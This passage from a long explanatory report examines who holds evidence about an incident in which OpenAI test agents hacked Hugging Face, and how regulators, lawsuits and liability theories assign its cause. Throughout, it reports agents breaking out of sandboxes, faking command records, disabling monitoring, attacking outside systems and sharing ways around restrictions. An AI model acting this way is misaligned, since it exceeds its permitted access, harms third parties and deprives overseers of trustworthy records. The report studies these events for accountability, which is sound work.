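| Records of the attacked systems | The victim | What the attacker did, and when | Very little, unless the victim publishes them |
| Logs of the agent's actions and instructions | The developer or tester | Which agent acted, and what it had permission to do | Reconstruct some actions from the victim's records |
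| The agent's written reasoning | The developer or tester | The reasons the agent gave | Guess at the motive from what the agent took |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | Whether the model would act the same way in other conditions | Test the public version, with its filters on |
| Training records | The developer | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Compare published experiments on other models |
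| Alerts and staff messages | The developer | What the company knew, and who decided to continue | Rely on leaks and the company's own timeline |
| Account and payment records | The developer or a hosting company | Whether a person directed the agent | Trace internet addresses and reused files |

The victim's records mostly show who did it, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence about why. A developer accused of negligence therefore holds the evidence that could shift attention to its model or to one of its users, and can choose what to publish first.

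In the invented hospital case, the evidence would be more scattered, and no one could judge all five explanations from their own files. The supplier would have the database log and the engineer's written warning, the developer of the underlying model would have its training records, and only the publisher of the drug file might be able to tell who had altered it.

### What outsiders worked out for themselves

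Hugging Face learned about as much as a capable victim can learn alone. It used more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, map the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It also recognised that the agents seemed to be running on software made for security research. But it couldn't identify the model they used, and without that nobody could ask the right company for the rest of the evidence.

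Outsiders can learn more about an incident when agents leave their messages in public. On 4 September the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agents had been given a web research task and had turned the site into a message board, where they shared answers and ways around their sandbox's restrictions. In the posts, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI had to confirm this, and did, because anybody can sign a post with a company's name. The researchers could already see what the agents had done and some of the reasons they gave, but not how OpenAI had trained them or whether its staff had noticed.

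A developer may also fail to find evidence that it already has. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident partly because the company was in a hurry to disclose what it knew and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. It discovered the gap while preparing records for METR, so the outside investigation helped to improve the evidence even before it began. A developer that hasn't disclosed an incident may have missed it rather than hidden it, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened.

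The records may be unreliable, because agents can sometimes alter them. Wijk and colleagues found faked command records, and according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Investigators therefore need some logs that the agent can't reach, and the victim's logs may be the best check on the developer's.

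### California's allegation about undisclosed incidents

State attorneys general asked for much of the missing evidence within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, requests all materials on ExploitGym, on earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and on notes that an agent apparently left for future versions of itself.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged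 cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned activity, and that the suit appears to single it out. In a longer version of his reply, in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he adds that OpenAI published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. OpenAI doesn't address either figure in the published replies.

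If both figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of the cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The attorney general's office blurs this distinction when it calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that gets past a network filter to read a public web page might count as a loss of control, but that is very different from breaking into a company. The 80 cases also aren't directly comparable with the 100 or more organisations OpenAI had warned by October, since one incident can affect several organisations.

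The undisclosed cases could change the argument over cause. OpenAI could hardly keep calling the July attack an outlier if its agents had escaped its control dozens of times in other ways. Many such escapes would strengthen the case for misalignment, and the dates when staff learned of each one would strengthen or weaken the case for negligence.

Even a state that has served subpoenas is basing its case partly on public accounts. Its complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's staff found the stolen credentials first, and Hugging Face then confirmed the match.

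### What outside reviewers could study

The fullest outside account of the attack is the August report by Wijk and colleagues, and its limits affect which explanation it can support. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Wijk and colleagues note that the company defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on that week. The date range on their full report starts on 26 June, more than a month after an agent left the first note on the old message board.

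The report came from a study of what the agents did and why, so it contains much evidence about misalignment but little about how managers handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's account of that. The report neither clears OpenAI of negligence nor amounts to an independent finding against it.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

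METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, is more generous. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and Anthropic's employees may tell it confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the incidents. It released a report on 5 November about how fast Anthropic is speeding up its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this report is separate from the investigation.

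The terms on which METR works at Anthropic have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review, though Anthropic did neither. Under the newer terms, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design.

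In September, Altman promised outside evaluators the same level of access, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR and three other organisations offers less. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. But under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

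Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI answers, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report, that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An assessor might learn a lot about a model without reading Slack, but an investigator trying to find out who knew about the message board in June would need those messages more than almost anything else.

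The assessments are also mostly about questions other than what caused the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could show whether OpenAI would now notice the behaviour seen in July, but it isn't an investigation of the attack.

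### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Developers have good reason not to publish the transcript of a successful attack, because it contains working methods and sometimes live passwords that could help the next attacker. But that risk does little to justify withholding the transcript from a vetted investigator who reads it on the company's own computers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have already let outsiders read such transcripts.

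Privacy is a strong reason to withhold records when they are a customer's conversations, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. It is a much weaker reason for a hacking test, in which the developer is the only user. The test's logs may contain data stolen from victims, but a reviewer can leave that data out.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the training records that show how a model learned to cheat also show how its developer made it capable. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions to METR's November report, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of showing others how to go faster. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown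 Calls* notes that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a report about the speed of research, where the method is the secret, but weaker for a report about an incident. A reviewer could report, without explaining how to build a better model, that a certain kind of task had rewarded agents for breaking out of their sandbox. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a notice that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know which questions it covers.

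None of the three reasons justifies letting a company choose which employees a reviewer may interview, since a confidentiality agreement would protect the same secrets. A company might fear that a report will present an engineer's mistaken remark as fact. It might also fear an accurate remark, particularly when anything in writing could reach a court.

The reviewers have an interest in staying on good terms with the companies they study. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models from these companies and needs them to invite it back. Governments can also depend on companies for access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AISI.

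### What the law requires developers to report

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after loss of control or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Much the same events | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
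| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

It isn't clear that any of these rules would have covered the Hugging Face attack. California's rule on loss of control applies only if somebody dies or is hurt. Its rule on deception applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The faked records might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than their developer. The European Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that exemption might apply to a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The voluntary code does list serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline.

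So OpenAI could have kept most of the alleged 80 cases to itself without breaking these reporting rules. The company wrote in September, after the wiki discovery, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. The law also lacks a clear standard for such cases.

A report to an authority may not reach the public either. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year.

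The duties to keep evidence are even weaker. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. The European code asks developers to keep incident documentation for five years. It also asks for an analysis of the root cause, if the developer knows it. The Act goes further for high-risk systems, whose providers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later finding about its cause until they have told the authorities. These rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. No rule this specific protects training records or staff messages about an unreleased model.

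### Proposals for an independent investigator

METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants them to answer include which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or tried to deceive people, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

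These questions are mostly about the model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues would start with management's decisions. An investigator who starts from only one of these would probably find the kind of cause they were sent to look for, so whoever writes the terms of reference strongly influences the result.

Some critics want an investigator with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air crashes. The board can compel companies to produce evidence. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet. It also names contributing factors along with a probable cause, so it can cite both a bad sensor and a careless airline. Much of its success depends on flight recorders, which aircraft must carry. AI developers have no equivalent duty to keep a record that their agents can't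 alter.

The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022, could not compel evidence and relied on companies to cooperate. Its best-known report, in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers got into senior American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft had said publicly that it had probably found the root cause. It later realised that it had no evidence for this, but left the statement uncorrected for months. It published a correction only as the board was finishing its review, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to issue one. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members.

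## How lawsuits fix a cause

When there is no independent investigator, a lawsuit is often the only way an outsider can make a developer hand over its evidence. But the judge or jury decides only whether the defendant is legally responsible to the plaintiff, and the legal theory behind the claim determines which of the conditions that led to the incident matter.

Most claims over accidents are for negligence, which requires the plaintiff to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A duty is a legal obligation to take care towards people in the plaintiff's position. A defendant breaches it by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have. Damage is an actual loss, such as an injury or a repair bill.

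Causation has two parts. The breach must pass the but-for test, or the slightly looser "substantial factor" test that California juries use. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the breach, which usually means that the risk of that kind of harm is what made the conduct careless. Suppose an auditor who came to examine the hospitals' corrupted dosing records had slipped on the stairs and broken a leg. The supplier's decision to stop paying a pharmacist would pass the but-for test for both the broken leg and the patients' wrong doses. A court would hold the supplier responsible only for the doses, because preventing wrong doses was the reason to employ a pharmacist.

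This is a legal way of selecting causes, and it can result in more than one. If the supplier and the publisher of the drug file were both careless, a jury could find both liable.

A case can also end before anyone examines the cause. On 18 November OpenAI argued that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. If the judge agrees, claims that OpenAI should have warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter could fail regardless of what caused the shooting.

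### What each legal theory treats as the cause

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, so a plaintiff looks for a dangerous feature or a missing warning. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, says that courts weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn under strict liability, which concerns what was wrong with the product, and again under negligence, which concerns what the company did wrong.

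A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a community, such as a factory's pollution of a town's water. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" category, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law.

Computer-crime law requires intent or knowledge. The main federal statute covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and California's requires them to do so "knowingly and without permission". Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed. He thinks prosecutors would have to show that somebody was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway.

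| Legal theory | What counts as the cause | Main difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | A decision that fell short of reasonable care | The injured company has not sued |
| Product defect | A feature of the design, or a missing warning | OpenAI never sold the research model |
| Public nuisance | A continuing condition that endangers the public | The danger must outweigh the social value of the testing |
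| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Private plaintiffs must show a loss of their own and can't win damages |
| Computer crime | A person's knowing or intentional act | No human told the agents to attack |

Lawyers often plead several theories together because they can't predict which a judge will accept. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Neither of the two main suits over the Hugging Face attack pleads negligence, although much of the public argument has been about whether there was negligence.

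### The public-interest suit of 29 September

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he wanted "somebody" to sue. Hugging Face, which the chip company Nvidia had agreed to buy, had indicated that it wouldn't.

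LASST's account of the cause starts with OpenAI's decision to test hacking agents without its usual filters. The complaint, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that agents took administrator control of Artifactory, the software package server, on 26 June, nine days before OpenAI's responders found signs of it. OpenAI then repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, which gave the agents another chance. The complaint also cites the agents' written reasoning as evidence against the company, including one agent's remark that the plan was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

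The group asks the court to treat the attack as a violation of California's computer-crime statute, so it has to prove knowledge. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first claim would require a court to attribute an agent's apparent knowledge to the company. Matthew Tokson, another law professor quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything that isn't human.

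The second claim depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. By 7 July they knew that something had taken over Artifactory, but that doesn't mean they knew agents would enter another company's systems. Willful blindness normally means deliberately avoiding the truth, and the responders investigated. Internal messages could make this claim much stronger or defeat it.

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company therefore can't excuse itself simply by saying that its AI was misaligned. The law is of limited help to LASST, because it removes a defence without proving any part of the plaintiff's case. A company can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its agents and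 still argue that none of its employees knew what the agents would do.

LASST wasn't a victim of the attack, so it also has to show that it can sue. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverting resources can be a sufficient loss if an organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and wasn't just preparing to sue. That makes LASST's argument plausible, though OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is the group's ordinary work.

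LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The group is not asking for damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The order would apply to "knowingly" accessing computers, so it would largely repeat existing law, and the same argument about knowledge would arise in the next incident. But violating the order would be contempt of court, and Whitmer hopes that this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

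OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), it also points to its published technical report, its slower development and a model it held back for safety reasons. There were no reports of a ruling by mid-November.

### California's suit of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court seven weeks later. He doesn't have to show that the state lost money, and he openly rejects the misalignment explanation. In CBS News, he calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety, and contrasts this with "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok." The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Engadget's *California sues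 OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

Even so, Bonta's case depends on the evidence of misalignment. According to Broadband Breakfast, he accuses OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The worse the models were known to behave, the more foreseeable the attack was, but Bonta objects to using that behaviour as an excuse.

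The state's best evidence of carelessness may come from after July. On 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. By then OpenAI had announced stronger security, and nobody could call such an escape unimaginable. However, the harm was trivial, and the rapid detection is some evidence of improvement.

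The complaint alleges nuisance and unfair competition. The nuisance claim requires the court to weigh the danger of unsafe testing against its social value. OpenAI can reply that tests without filters show how dangerous a model is before criminals find out, but it would also have to explain why such tests need internet access. The unfair competition claim is partly about misleading statements on safety, which a judge could find deceptive without deciding why the agents attacked anyone.

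Bonta wants court-ordered monitoring and secure test environments, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its records. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, they would owe about $88 million.

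OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "misaligned model activity", a challenge that it says every major laboratory has identified. As a legal answer, this has a serious weakness because it helps the state prove foreseeability. If every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI can hardly have been surprised by it. The reply helps OpenAI more on breach, where the company could borrow Hobbhahn's argument that the problem is simply hard. But the state can still blame OpenAI for running its models where they could reach outsiders.

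Another suit weakens the complaint about being singled out. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business over alleged loss-of-control events at several of them (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Whitmer is among the lawyers. In California's own suit, no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

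### Weil's case for strict liability

Days after OpenAI's admission, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that developers should pay for this kind of harm no matter how careful they were. He says that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee perfectly. But an AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so a plaintiff has to prove that the company or its staff were negligent. Weil thinks this is difficult when developers themselves can't verify that a model is aligned and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

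One possible reform is to treat AI agents like employees. Weil uses the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the first bouncer, because they were pursuing a high score the company had told them to seek. But an agent pursuing a goal of its own would resemble the second, and the company would probably escape liability. A developer would therefore be better off in court if its agent had been more seriously misaligned. The outcome would also depend on the agent's motive, which is the hardest fact to establish.

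Weil prefers the rule for people who keep wild animals. Someone whose tiger mauls a neighbour is liable however strong the cage was, because a tiger remains dangerous despite reasonable care. Courts treat blasting with explosives and crop dusting the same way. He places frontier AI development in this category because the attack happened even though OpenAI had a written rule against such conduct, had trained its models to follow it and had isolated the test environment.

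Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide whether bad training, a careless manager or a flaw in the package server was mainly to blame. It would still need evidence that OpenAI's agents did the damage, but that is usually easier to get than evidence of why they did it.

A common objection is that negligence is the fairer test. Tokson says some people would rather ask whether the company was negligent or the escape was an accident that nobody could have foreseen. A well-known American case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), supports them. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, reasoning that negligence law was enough because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. The warnings that OpenAI missed suggest that ordinary care could have prevented the July attack too. They became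 public after Weil wrote, and his remark that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" now looks too generous. That weakens his example more than his proposal, which is meant for a developer that does everything reasonable and still loses control.

The comparison with wild animals is also open to challenge, because every tiger is dangerous, whereas most agents in OpenAI's evaluations never joined the attack. The same models also behave far better with ordinary instructions and safeguards. The older rule for domestic animals may fit better. It makes owners strictly liable only if they know that their animal has a dangerous tendency. Under that rule, a developer that had no warning about its model would escape strict liability, but one that had already seen its agents break into other systems probably would not.

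Critics might also worry that strict liability would discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, though this isn't very convincing, since a developer that skipped the tests would still pay for what its released model did. A more serious worry is that it would discourage developers from admitting to accidents, because almost all the public evidence about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Strict liability would therefore need to come with a legal duty to report incidents.

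Weil concedes that liability stops deterring a company once the possible harm exceeds what it could pay. He therefore wants developers to be required to carry insurance as soon as they use a model internally, and he wants punitive damages scaled to the risks no insurer would cover. He says bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer liable when its AI does something that would be wrongful if a human did it and no user or intermediary was at fault.

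### What discovery can change

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows how much a company's records can change an accepted explanation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Driver distraction seemed the obvious cause, and Tesla maintained throughout that it was to blame.

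The plaintiffs asked for the data the car had recorded around the moment of impact. Tesla said it didn't have the full recording. Experts working for the plaintiffs examined the car's Autopilot computer and found traces showing that it had sent the recording to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The data turned out to be on Tesla's servers. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately and blamed clumsy handling.

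At trial, the plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the danger ahead but had neither warned McGee nor switched itself off. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

The recording helped to establish a second cause, which the company's explanation had left out, though the driver still received most of the blame. The jury's percentages add up to 100 because jurors were dividing responsibility, not measuring how much of the crash each cause produced, which no recording could have shown.

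The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's statement because they could examine the car. People suing an AI developer usually have only the victim's logs to examine, and must otherwise rely on the developer's search of its own files. Discovery gives them some protection. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for destroying records. Plaintiffs can also question employees under oath. In the OpenAI cases, they would want to question the staff who received the alerts on 27 June and those who approved the restart on 7 July.

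Developers will probably resist broad requests. When a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case in 2025, the company objected that the plaintiffs hadn't first narrowed their request to relevant ones. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog, it compared the request to searching the private emails of Google's users. That argument would be much weaker for the ExploitGym logs, which contain no customers' conversations.

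### Why many cases end without a finding

A settlement usually ends a case before anyone decides the cause. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled for an undisclosed amount a suit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car had crashed on Autopilot six years earlier. Before a settlement, parties often exchange documents under a court order that bars them from publishing what they receive, so a plaintiff's lawyers may know much more about an incident than regulators or other victims.

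Arbitration moves a dispute out of court to a private decision-maker, usually because a customer accepted a contract that requires it. AI companies have already tried to force antitrust claims into arbitration. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to do this with users' claims, and *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) describes a similar attempt by Elon Musk's AI company. Arbitration is a bigger obstacle for injured customers than for outsiders, such as the companies that agents attacked, because outsiders usually have no contract with the developer. It doesn't stop a state from suing to enforce its own laws.

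Hugging Face could probably have brought the simplest negligence claim, since it was the direct victim and could show repair costs. Delangue said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes like these, but that his company would not take legal action at that time. He later asked OpenAI to release the agents' full records and provide $100 million in computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that nothing obliges OpenAI to do either, because Delangue hasn't sued and no regulator has ordered disclosure.

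Whitmer told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" Hugging Face had not acted. Suing would also have let OpenAI argue that Hugging Face shared the fault, since the agents got in through two flaws in its software for processing datasets. Hugging Face would also have had to open its records to OpenAI's lawyers.

Courts are also slow. The jury in *Benavides* reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. If the suits over the Hugging Face attack take half as long, judges will rule on July 2026 testing practices in autumn 2029, long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

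## Whom the public blames, and whether party decides it

Voters and politicians began assigning blame within days of OpenAI's admission, without waiting for a court. They had to rely on news reports, and some may have adopted their party's view.

### Dividing blame between a user, an AI and a developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how ordinary people assign blame when an AI system commits a crime. British and American participants, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, read a short invented story. In the basic version, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars.

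Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution, a version of the but-for test.

The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI's role in causing the loss at 80.4 on average and Brown's at 42.2. For blame, the averages were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned intention and foreseeability most often, followed by autonomy and rule-breaking.

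The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen the crime. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the bank, the result reversed, and participants rated him 82 for causing the loss and the AI 62.2. When he asked only for money, they rated the AI 79.5 and him 50.9. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal. After Brown mentioned his political plans, it concluded that money would give it more influence and robbed the bank. Participants rated the AI 78.1 and Brown 48, almost the same as when he had asked only for money.

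Much of the dispute over the word "rogue" was about whether the agents had adopted their own goal or cheated on the one they were given. These participants judged the two cases almost identically, so the distinction may matter less to the public than to the people arguing about it. But only about 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to make money and he chose to hack the bank, participants rated him 92.7 for causing the loss, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had made the same choice. They may have judged him more harshly because they thought a person is freer to refuse than an AI.

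The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the misalignment version, the developer had failed to run security tests that experts said could have revealed the problem, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. In the misuse version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI after its own tests showed the AI could suggest ways to attack banks.

| Average rating out of 100 | Developer | AI | User |
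| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chose the crime: cause | 81.8 | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| AI chose the crime: blame | 82.2 | 68.5 | 36.4 |
| User ordered the crime: cause | 77.9 | 54.3 | 85.7 |
| User ordered the crime: blame | 77.8 | 49.2 | 87.5 |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed the developer most. They also rated the developer above the AI as a cause, but that gap was small enough to be chance, while the gap in blame probably wasn't. When the user ordered the crime, participants blamed him most and the developer only somewhat less. They also thought the developer had been better able than the user to foresee the loss. This suggests that the public may still blame a company when a user is guilty.

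Adding a careless developer also lowered the user's ratings. When the AI chose the crime, Brown's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 in the second experiment to 38.1, while the AI's did not change significantly. Participants apparently saw no conflict between blaming the machine and blaming its maker. Nguyen and colleagues worry that calling agents "rogue" shields the company, but participants here read that the AI "took the initiative" and still blamed the developer most. However, they were also told as fact that the developer had been careless, which a real company would dispute.

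In the last experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Cal Newport used a similar division to argue that there had been no rogue agent. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 for causing the loss, the language model 68.7 and the user 25. A company that supplies the model for someone else's agent might reduce the blame a little by explaining that the model and the tool are separate, but its model would still get much of it.

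These results show how people first react, but they are a poor guide to how people would judge a contested incident. Each story began with the words "Investigations confirmed", so participants did not have to work out what had happened. No company spokesperson offered a rival explanation, no politician took a side, and no story involved a foreign state. Research on other machines has also produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite driving studies in which people blamed automated systems more than humans, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision.

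The Hugging Face attack also differs from the bank story because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that people might judge an instruction differently if it were part of a security test.

### What pollsters asked after July

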